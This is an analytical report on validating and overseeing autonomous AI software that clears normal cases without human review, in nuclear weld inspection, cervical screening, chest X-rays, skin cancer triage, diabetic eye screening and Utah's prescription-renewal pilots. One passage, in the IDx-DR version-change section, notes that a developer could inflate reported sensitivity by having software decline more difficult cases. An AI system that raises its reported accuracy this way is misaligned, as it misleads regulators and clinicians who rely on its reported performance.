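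If there were 40 flaws, finding them all would support a claim of about 93% detection at 95% confidence. But PNNL had already used the same data to evaluate the earlier version. The test is fair only if Trueflaw learned nothing about those mock-ups between the two evaluations, which neither document addresses.

These results show why a developer's success on one set of specimens is not enough. A model that had earlier performed well missed three flaws when another laboratory tried it on different mock-ups. The results don't show that the Ringhals model was unreliable, because that model was used on a different component and passed its own test.

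### Assisted and automated recognition

ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (E3327, 2021) distinguishes assisted defect recognition software, which helps a person find and evaluate flaws, from automated defect recognition software, which classifies a part as acceptable or rejectable without an operator. The guide covers assisted recognition and is not intended for systems whose results nobody reviews. It says automated systems may need additional tests or controls but doesn't specify them. The guide was written for X-ray images, though ASTM says some of its concepts may suit other methods.

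The ASTM guide calls for a lot of evidence even when software only assists inspectors. If a system is expected to detect 90% of flaws, showing this to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 202 flaws, and showing it to within one point takes 3,786. The guide also requires all the software's parameters to stay fixed after qualification. If a test result leads the developer to change the system, the test data must move into the training set and can no longer count towards qualification. So if PNNL's April results influenced the next version of the weld model, the data behind them could not help to qualify it.

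The Ringhals system has features of both assisted and automated analysis, which ASTM treats separately. It looks like assistance because inspectors review its results and decide what each flag means. But for any penetration where it flags nothing and nobody looks further, it works as an automated system. ASTM recognises that software whose output is critical to the operator's decision needs different settings from software that only draws attention to something, but it doesn't discuss the areas that an operator never opens.

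As one safeguard, the guide suggests that the software not register an inspection as complete until the operator has ticked a box for every flagged indication. This would make a warning harder to overlook, but it would not help the operator find a flaw that was never flagged.

### The US regulator and full autonomy

US plants were using this technology before Ringhals, but not as part of an official inspection. In February 2025 EPRI told utilities that they could use the head inspection model for oversight, as a backup, without qualifying it. Inspection companies could also begin developing procedures to qualify. EPRI expected the tool to support the independent second review that the industry requires, and perhaps to reduce the number of qualified examiners. Unqualified use is hard to reconcile with ENIQ's view that even a second check needs qualification, particularly if a plant employs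 fewer examiners because of the tool.

The NRC was still working out its approach. NRC staff members Hall and Bales (2025) said in *NRC and Artificial Intelligence* in June 2025 that many of the industry's uses of AI were in activities the NRC does not regulate, and that regulated uses were coming soon. An NRC working group told companies that, without guidance, both applicants and evaluators had difficulty judging whether a submission was complete. The group asked the companies whether they would prefer the NRC or the industry to take the lead.

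By January 2026 these questions were on the agenda of the regulator's annual inspection meeting. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists an industry talk on a qualification protocol for AI and an NRC talk on the agency's view of using machine learning in inspections. PNNL was also due to present its evaluation of commercial tools. In June, PNNL (2026) said its research for the NRC on AI and automated analysis was continuing.

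Going into 2026, the available guidance on full autonomy came from industry. EPRI Journal reported in December 2025 that regulators supported the current uses, which keep analysts involved, but that analysis with no human review would need substantial additional evidence and changes to the regulations. In the NRC's research, Elen and colleagues likewise describe current work as focused on assisted analysis rather than fully automated examinations.

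An analyst who opens only the flagged data is still involved, so a system like the one at Ringhals could count as a supported use. The harder question for the NRC is how much evidence to require for the data the analyst doesn't open.

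## Cervical smears and chest X-rays: clearing normal cases without a human reader

Since 1998, US laboratories have been allowed to file some cervical smears as normal without anyone looking at them. A smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cervical cells on a glass slide. A trained screener usually searches it under a microscope for cells that could develop into cancer. Only about one slide in 20 shows anything abnormal, so most of the work is confirming that slides are normal.

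### Filing a quarter of smears unread

AutoPap, from the US company NeoPath, scanned each slide and scored how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in September 1995, but only for rechecking slides that people had already screened. NeoPath then sought approval for AutoPap to screen slides first. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, an FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary review. The Gray Sheet reported that the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions after NeoPath supplied new data. On ENIQ's ladder, NeoPath was asking to move AutoPap from a second check to a substitute for part of the human work, and the panel did not accept the evidence for the lower step as sufficient for the higher one.

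The FDA's approval of May 1998, recorded in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, let the system exempt up to 25% of successfully processed slides from further review. The system also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk", and trained staff had to operate it under a qualified supervisor or laboratory director.

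The trial behind the approval covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology*, describe how it put each slide through two procedures:

1. In ordinary practice, a screener read every slide, and the laboratory rechecked a random 10%.
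2. In the AutoPap procedure, the laboratory archived roughly the lowest-ranked quarter as normal. Screeners read the rest with the ranking in front of them, and the laboratory rechecked the highest-ranked slides, about 15%.

When the two results differed, the researchers investigated to find the right answer. The AutoPap procedure found more abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms.

Because a person had read every archived slide in the first procedure, the trial could reveal abnormalities that AutoPap had passed and a person had caught, but not those that both had missed, since nobody re-examined slides on which the two results agreed. The trial also compared whole procedures, and the second could have performed better overall even if archiving lost some cases, because rechecking the most suspicious slides should catch more than rechecking a random few. Judging the archiving itself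 requires knowing what was in the archived slides.

### What a British trial found in the cleared slides

That figure comes from a British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011). *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* recounts that by then the FDA had extended the approval to liquid-based slides, which are cleaner and easier to read, and the system had become FocalPoint. The trial tested FocalPoint and a rival system on samples from about 73,000 women in Greater Manchester. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the samples to manual reading alone and two thirds to both manual and automation-assisted reading. The manual screeners did not know which slides would also get an assisted reading. Where the two readings disagreed, the worse result decided the woman's care.

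The main comparison was between manual reading and assisted reading, in which the machine picks out 10 or 22 small areas of a slide for a person to examine. If any looks abnormal, the person screens the whole slide. Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for detecting CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat. The researchers recommended against adopting it, although it let screeners get through 60% to 80% more slides a day.

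Screeners missed most of the abnormal cases that machine-assisted reading failed to catch, even though the machine had shown them the abnormal cells. Kitchener and colleagues re-examined 61 cases that only manual reading had caught and found that this had happened in 46 of them. Some of the cells lay at the edge of the area the machine selected, and screeners found machine-assisted reading more monotonous than manual reading.

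FocalPoint's other function, clearing slides that nobody then needed to read, did much better. The rival system did not offer it.

| | All slides | Routine screening slides only |
|---|---|---|
| Slides ranked | 20,882 | 17,231 |
| Cleared as needing no further review | 4,569 | 3,740 |
| CIN2+ cases among all ranked slides | 321 | 222 |
| CIN2+ cases among cleared slides | 10 (3.1%) | 2 (0.9%) |

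Clearing the same number of slides at random would have missed about 70 of the 321 cases. The trial had deliberately added samples from clinics that investigate abnormal results, and eight of the ten actual misses were among the 829 cleared slides that did not come from routine screening. About 1% of those 829 slides came from women with CIN2+, about 18 times the rate among cleared routine slides, which is good support for the FDA's exclusion of high-risk slides.

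Four of the ten missed cases were in the most serious category, and one of these was an early-stage cancer. Screeners also gave the cleared slides a rapid review, a check of about 90 seconds that English laboratories used on negative results. The review missed all four, and the slides it did pick out came from women with nothing worse than mild changes.

The true number of misses may be higher than ten, because the researchers did not refer women for further examination if every reading was negative. Of the 4,569 women with cleared slides, 4,452 had no referral. The researchers therefore suggested following such women for three years and testing them for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer.

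### How virus testing took over the easy cases

In April 2014, the FDA approved an HPV test for first-line cervical screening, according to Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST*. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes the test as the first of its kind. In a programme that screens with such a test first, most women test negative and the laboratory does not need to examine their cells, so screeners mainly read slides from women who carry the virus.

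This removes most of the slides that FocalPoint was good at clearing. The remaining women are at higher risk, much like the group the FDA excluded in 1998. Research on automation has shifted towards this group. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology*, modelled the technology as a way of sorting women who had already tested positive. BD, which now owns FocalPoint, still offers US laboratories the option of leaving up to 25% of slides unread. A March 2022 revision of BD's manual removed the CE mark, the label showing that a device meets EU requirements.

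### Chest X-rays

That same month, the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced a CE mark for ChestLink, which it called the first approved imaging software to make diagnoses autonomously. ChestLink issues the final report on X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *Autonomous Radiology AI*, preferred the term "partial autonomy", which is more accurate. ChestLink has the same kind of authority as the Ringhals model.

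ChestLink is in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices (I, IIa, IIb and III). According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit first runs a clinic's own X-rays through the software to see what share it can clear, then evaluates its performance in use before letting it report alone.

That share depends heavily on the patients. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a Danish test on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. Radiologists who had not seen the software's results classified only 429 of the X-rays as normal, and AuntMinnie reports that ChestLink cleared 120 of these, or 7.8% of the whole workload. Oxipit had expected to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). The higher figures are more plausible where more patients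 are healthy. In a UK study of 82,761 X-ray reports, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians had judged about 45% normal.

The published miss rates are low, but the company itself reported most of them. Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8% in a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, so the software cleared about two in every 1,000 abnormal images, none of them with critical findings. According to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, the company also reported a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors at its pilot sites, which processed more than 500,000 X-rays. At that sensitivity, the software would have cleared about one in every 100 abnormal X-rays, so both claims can be true only if someone judged all of those misses harmless. The claim of no clinically relevant errors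 therefore depends on who made that judgement and how long they followed the patients.

ChestLink remains on the European market and still holds its class IIb certificate. The Swedish imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

### Suspected skin cancer

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, is in the highest class, III, although a missed lung tumour can be as dangerous as a missed melanoma. It assesses patients whose family doctors have referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. DERM then assigns the lesion to one of several types, choosing the more severe type if the lesion has features of more than one. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. Otherwise a dermatologist reviews the images.

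The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before any NHS use. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows use for three years while the company gathers evidence. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

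DERM runs a fixed algorithm, and its conditions of use limit which cases it may clear. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, for example because they are under hair or a nail, or on the palm or sole. NICE also requires a clinician to review the images of people with black or brown skin, because there is little evidence for these groups. In one of the main studies none of the participants had black skin, and in another 1% did. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* puts the share of patients sent to a clinician under this rule at 2% to 4%.

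NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent. It advises hospitals to consider starting with a clinician's second read and says they can move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence", but it does not say how many cases that takes. To support a claim of 95% sensitivity, DERM would have to catch 59 cancers without missing any. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so a hospital would need to double-check nearly 1,000 eligible lesions to see that many.

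In data from NHS services that NICE reviewed, DERM detected 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed with a recent version of the software and had a final outcome. In one study, DERM detected 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from images detected 97%. In another, DERM detected 96% and dermatologists who saw patients in person detected 94%. NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither study tested whether they were equivalent, and the plausible range for DERM's detection rate in the first study was 85% to 98%.

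In *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool*, Philpott (2024) quotes the more flattering figure that 99.8% of DERM's benign results were correct. However, cancer is uncommon enough that discharging patients at random would be right about 94% of the time.

Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 eligible lesions, 60 of them cancers. At a sensitivity of 95% and the 42% specificity used in the company's economic model, it would discharge about 398 people, three of them with cancer. NICE's assessors estimated that a clinician's review could raise sensitivity to 98%, which would leave about one missed cancer. But at two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, they would return 160 to 200 people to the urgent queue to catch about two cancers. Whether the second read is worth doing depends on how many other patients wait longer as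 a result.

Responsibility is harder to assign once the second read stops. NICE's guidance does not override health professionals' responsibility for decisions about individual patients, but no professional sees a lesion that DERM discharges. Under the guidance, providers should also have arrangements for authorising and monitoring new devices. In practice, a person can answer only for the hospital's decision to let DERM work alone.

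### Why the clearly normal cases go first

Organisations usually trust machines to stop a process before they trust them to approve a result. These medical systems appear to reverse that order, since clearing a patient is an approval. They do so because most cases are normal and the software can be limited to the easiest of them, so it doesn't have to name a disease or settle a borderline case. Regulators can also limit the harm from errors by capping the share of cases the software may clear and excluding patients who are more likely to be ill.

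A positive result can lead to a biopsy or surgery, which is a good reason to have a person confirm it. Few results are positive, so this takes little time. Systems that also issue positive results on their own, as one for diabetic eye disease does, need further justification. In mammography, software can instead replace one of two readers while a radiologist still decides.

The obvious objection is that nobody sees a miss, as with a crack in an unflagged area. If the software clears someone who has cancer, that person goes home, and the mistake may not be noticed until symptoms appear.

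Human readers also make mistakes that go unnoticed, because often nobody looks at an X-ray again after one radiologist reports it as normal. English laboratories checked negative smears again, but this caught none of the most serious cases that FocalPoint had cleared. So the objection doesn't show that a person should read every case. It is a stronger objection to software that repeats the same mistake. One screener may notice what another would miss, but a program that doesn't change will clear the same kind of lesion in every hospital that uses it, and may give a patient who returns for another test the same wrong result.

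### Checking a sample of the cleared cases

A hospital can look for such mistakes by having people read a random sample of the cleared cases without telling them what the software decided. AutoPap's quality-control condition did not require this. In the approval trial, the second reviews went to the highest-ranked slides, which people had already read, so they checked the screeners' work but not the archived slides. Skin Analytics offers the NHS a discount for sharing biopsy results, but these have a similar gap because patients whom DERM discharges will not normally have a biopsy.

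The rarer the misses, the more cases a random sample must include to find one. In the DERM example, there is one missed cancer for every 133 people discharged. The company charges £17 for a second read by its own dermatologist, so finding one miss would cost about £2,300 if the dermatologist always recognised it. FocalPoint's cleared routine slides included one known miss in 1,870. Manchester's screeners managed eight or nine slides an hour, so finding that miss would take about 220 hours at their rate.

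Proving that misses are rare takes longer still. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one cleared slide in 1,000 contains missed disease, a laboratory would have to read 2,995 cleared slides and find none. That is about two thirds of the slides FocalPoint cleared in the trial, so the audit would use up most of the reading work saved. Even then, a system with FocalPoint's measured miss rate would fail the audit about four times in five, because the sample would contain at least one miss.

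Small audits are also poor at detecting deterioration. If a laboratory cleared 10,000 routine slides a year and reread 1,000, the audit would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding no misses after the miss rate had doubled. High agreement between the readers and the software would offer little reassurance either. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women in China, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI had classified as normal. With 19 slides in 20 normal, labelling slides as normal at random would be right about 95% of the time.

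Sampling works much better if hospitals using the same frozen version of the system pool their results. England screened 3.6 million women in 2008–09. If FocalPoint had cleared 22% of their slides, a 5% sample would have been about 40,000 slides, containing around 21 misses. A doubling to 42 would be easy to detect, and the audit would use a twentieth of the reading time saved. But pooling can hide a problem at one site, such as a badly adjusted camera, so each hospital would still need its own checks when it starts using the system.

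Auditors can also concentrate on cases that the software only just cleared. In MAVARIC, the routine slides ranked immediately above the cleared group were about six times as likely to come from women with CIN2+, which suggests that the riskiest cleared slides lie near the cut-off. Checking those slides finds more misses per hour, but it would overlook an unfamiliar abnormality that the software scores as clearly normal. Auditors can test sensitivity without waiting for rare disease to turn up by slipping known positive cases into the ordinary workload, as the nuclear industry does with "Judas" tubes, but this too covers only the kinds of disease that somebody thought to include.

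All of these checks need a reliable way of recognising a miss. If the auditor tends to misread the same cases as the software, the audit will undercount misses. It helps to use a different kind of test, such as a virus test for women whose smears the software cleared. Hospitals can also check cancer records for people they discharged, which catches cases that no reader would have recognised at the time. But English women were invited for cervical screening only every three or five years, so by the time a problem appears in the records, the software may have cleared several more years of cases.

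## Diabetic eye disease: a diagnosis issued without a clinician

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes for retinopathy, which is damage to the retina. No clinician has to look at the photographs. Unlike software that only clears normal cases and leaves every suspicious one to a person, it gives a result for both. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

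Retinopathy is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR moves the test to the family doctor's office.

### From photograph to result

1. **Photographs.** A member of staff with four hours' training takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the area of sharpest vision.
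2. **Quality check.** One program checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times.
3. **Analysis.** Separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned model combines their outputs.
4. **Result.** If the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, it tells the clinic to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it says to rescreen in 12 months.

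If the photographs never pass the quality check, the system gives no result. According to the FDA's label, the clinic should then retest or refer the patient.

A specialist examines patients who test positive and decides on any treatment, but a negative result takes effect immediately and may stand for a year. Most of IDx-DR's sign-off authority therefore lies in its negative results, as with ChestLink and DERM, although it also diagnoses disease. The label says physicians should review the results and advise patients, but a family doctor can review only what the software reported. Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge that many family doctors would not feel comfortable judging a retina themselves.

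### A trial with the maker locked out

In 2017, at 10 primary care sites, the researchers enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. After the IDx-DR test, a certified photographer who didn't know the result took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a three-dimensional scan. Three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin, who also didn't see the software's output, graded the photographs by majority vote.

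IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director, shareholder and employee of the company. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept IDx away from the images and results until the data were final, a clearer separation than at Ringhals.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
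| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Imageability (share of graded participants who got a result) | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | None given |

The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those calculated from these counts because they come from a statistical model. The researchers recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases, and the model corrects the specificity figure for this.

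Both results beat their thresholds, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the software detects at least 85% of cases. The formal test didn't require this. The researchers only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. An inspector of reactor parts would normally quote the lower bound, which for IDx-DR is a sensitivity of roughly 82%.

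An almost identical version had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the tougher reference standard, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software analyzed, and partly to photographs taken by novices. A regulator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected about a quarter as many misses as actually occurred.

The software missed one case in eight, and it has no second reader. But it caught everyone in the more severe grades, including all 16 people with the most advanced form. At least 24 of the 25 people it missed were in the lowest grade that counts as more than mild. More worryingly, it missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

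Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, their sensitivity when examining eyes directly was 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved different patients, and this trial had no comparison group of ophthalmologists, so it can't show that the software is better than they are.

### People without a usable result

The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and people who had already had retinal treatment. Such people are more likely to have severe disease, which the software detects well, so including them might have raised its sensitivity. But a clinic that tests someone with blurred vision has no trial evidence to rely on.

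Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no grade from the reading centre and 33 had no result from the software. The accuracy figures cover the other 819. Nearly half of the people left out had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those included. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those included. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two proportions suggests the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

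If the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded people, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the 85% threshold but high enough to pass the formal test.

The FDA's 2022 review of a later version, reproduced by Innolitics, gives two calculations that include the people whose photographs the software could not read. Counting them all as errors lowers the original version's sensitivity to 85.2% and its specificity to 85.9%. But a clinic that follows the label won't clear these people. If it refers them all, the sensitivity of the whole process is 87.7%, and the extra referrals leave specificity at 85.9%. Unreadable photographs therefore mainly add to workload, provided the clinic refers the patients and they go.

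### What a clear result is worth

The chance that a clear result is right depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of patients who have it,

share of clear results that are right = specificity × (1 − *p*) / [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

The table applies the trial's main figures to 1,000 patients who all get a result.

| | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
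|---|---|---|
| Ill and referred | 209 | 44 |
| Ill but cleared | 31 | 6 |
| Not ill but referred | 71 | 88 |
| Not ill and cleared | 689 | 862 |
| Clear results that are right | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Referrals that are right | 75% | 33% |

The 24% is roughly the disease rate in the trial, where deliberate recruitment had raised it. Of the 500 analysed participants enrolled in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, the software would clear about 25 people with the disease per 1,000 screened.

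For many patients, the alternative to IDx-DR is no examination. Suppose that, of 240 people with the disease, half would have gone to a specialist who detected 73% of cases. The specialists would find about 88 of them, while IDx-DR, used on all 240, would refer 209. This rough comparison assumes that everyone attends their referral, but it helps explain why a regulator might accept a test that misses one case in eight.

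The comparison looks worse for a patient who would have seen a specialist but skips the visit after a clear result. That patient also loses a chance to have other diseases found. IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, and it cleared six of the 11 participants who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. The FDA's 2018 decision summary (reproduced by Innolitics) argues that some missed patients will be caught at their annual eye examination, but the software is meant for people who often don't have one.

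The FDA also argues that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings will offer more chances to find it. A second test would reduce the 31 missed cases to about four if errors in successive years were independent, but they probably aren't. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them the software produced the same result every time. This consistency is desirable, but it means that a second test a week later would probably repeat the mistake. A test a year later is useful mainly because the disease may by then have reached a grade that the software detects more reliably.

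### The FDA's conditions

The FDA put IDx-DR in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and attached "special controls", which are legal conditions for every device of that type. The maker must:

- document the software and analyse how it could fail, including through poor images and cyberattacks;
- test its accuracy under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals, and measure how results vary between operators and cameras;
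- provide a training programme and show that trained users can take adequate photographs;
- write a protocol defining which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- warn users that the result covers only the named disease and that patients need follow-up.

The FDA limited IDx-DR to one camera, the Topcon NW400, and to adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The trial supports these limits because it tested the system only with that camera and in such patients.

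The special controls set no minimum sensitivity for later devices. They also don't require anyone to re-examine a sample of the people the software clears. Like all device makers, the maker must report adverse events, but clinics will rarely learn that the software missed a case.

The FDA's reviews contain little evidence about how the product performs in use. In 2022, four years after authorisation, the maker supported its new version with images from the 2017 trial instead of outcomes from clinics that had been using the product. The trial suggests that clinics may struggle to take readable photographs. The original version could read only 63% of the first sets, which were taken without drops, and nearly a quarter of participants eventually needed drops. A busy clinic that gives up early will have many more patients without a result than the 4% in the trial.

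### Changing a qualified system

The protocol for changes specifies when the maker must return to the FDA. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker must file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), before selling the new version. The filing must show that the new version is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Smaller changes don't require a filing. Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a plan for specific future changes, which the maker can then make without a new filing if it follows the plan.

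Version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, went through the 510(k) route because the maker had replaced the program that checks image quality. The maker ran the new version on stored images from 850 trial participants:

| | Original version | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people detected | 173 | 171 |
| Ill people cleared | 25 | 24 |
| Ill people with no result | 5 | 8 |
| Sensitivity among people with a result | 87.4% | 87.7% |
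| All people with no result | 31 | 41 |

Sensitivity rose slightly even though the new version detected two fewer ill people, because it gave no result for three more ill people, and those without a result are left out of the calculation. These differences are too small to matter much here, but they show how a developer could raise its software's reported accuracy by having it decline more of the difficult cases. Regulators therefore need to see the number of refusals alongside the accuracy.

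Reusing stored images saves money and lets the maker compare both versions on the same patients. But it can't fully test a new quality check, because the operators in 2017 had retaken photographs in response to the old one. The maker therefore also tested the new version with inexperienced users in a simulated clinic. Developers may also have studied the trial images by then, so ASTM's rule against reusing test data that prompted a change would be a useful safeguard.

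### Should the maker pay for misses?

A family doctor who uses IDx-DR as directed cannot realistically catch a wrong reading. Holding that doctor liable would punish someone who could not have prevented the error, which is the main argument for holding the maker of an autonomous system liable instead. The maker chose the training data and the cut-off between referring and clearing patients, knows the error rate, and can spread the cost of errors across every test it sells. Liability would also give it a financial reason to look for missed cases, which the special controls do not. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis.

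One reply is that the maker doesn't control the clinic, where staff may test someone with symptoms, use the wrong camera or fail to arrange a referral. This is a reason to divide liability, with the maker responsible for wrong readings of valid photographs and the clinic for the rest. Stored images and logs would make it easier to tell which was at fault.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it would miss cases. If the software clears 31 ill people per 1,000 tested, the rate its label implies, it is hard to call the product defective or the maker careless. Patients who had to prove fault might get nothing, even under a rule that formally made the maker liable. The law could instead require payment for every harmful miss regardless of fault. If payments averaged $1,000 across those 31 misses, they would add $31 to the price of every test. The maker might also lower the software's cut-off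 for referral, which would reduce misses but send more healthy patients to specialists.

Makers can also argue that a missed diagnosis leaves a patient no worse off if they would otherwise have had no test. This is persuasive for patients who never see a specialist, but not for those who cancelled an appointment because of the result. On balance, the case for maker liability is strongest when the software does worse than its published error rate, for example after a faulty update. Misses within that rate are expected, so deciding who should compensate patients for them depends little on whether anyone was at fault.

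### Utah's withdrawal of physician review

In a Utah pilot, software from Doctronic, a company with an AI health chatbot, authorises treatment by renewing existing prescriptions. To allow this, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of certain state rules for 12 months.

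The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or bottle. The software checks a pharmacy database, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances, and cannot start a treatment or change a dose.

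The agreement removes physician review in three phases:

1. A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards.
3. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The software gains release authority in phase two, when review comes too late to stop a patient from taking the first tablets. Pharmacists know which renewals come from the AI and can refer any of them to a physician, but they don't repeat the medical assessment.

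According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later tightened the first step. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 reviewed prescriptions on its own, and the office must approve the move to phase two. This is sensible because success with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. Even so, 250 reviews without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that such errors affect fewer than about 1.2% of renewals. The agreement's review plan also lists agreement with physicians as a measure but sets no pass mark.

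In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every order, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

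The 97% figure is generous because one approval out of two counts as success. The 91% is closer to what matters for phase two, when nobody will be there to ask for more information first. But disagreement doesn't prove that the software was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as with each other. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that, about three months in, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that the disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

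The software also referred 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would weaken the evidence from phase one, because the physicians reviewed a more cautious version. IDx-DR's maker had to lock its software for the trial and define which later changes would need review. Doctronic's proposal instead provides for regular updates and retraining on clinical outcomes. Utah could restart the count of 250 after any change that makes approval easier.

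Doctronic also promised that an AI judge would review every patient interaction. Once physicians look at only a sample, this judge will be the only reviewer of most renewals, but the agreement does not require a test of how many bad renewals it catches.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, a defence that applies only to phase one. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law whom the state lists as an adviser, considers the safeguards meaningful, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

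Utah's approach to liability partly follows the argument for holding makers responsible. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must carry insurance or set aside their own funds. IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, and quotes Oskowitz as saying "we will take the risk". But every renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician. According to the state's FAQ, the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged, yet under the agreement the licensing division will not enforce several conduct rules against a provider who serves only as the named prescriber. In phase two, the name on the prescription may therefore belong to someone who hasn't seen the case and whom the division has agreed not to discipline for that.

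Utah has since gone further with Nolla Health, whose software issues first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician will approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. The software will then prescribe on its own for 500 patients, and physicians will review those prescriptions daily after they are issued. After that, physicians will check a weekly sample. Even if the software made no errors with the first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That may be tolerable for creams, which the software must choose from preapproved options, but it would not be for drugs that can do serious harm.

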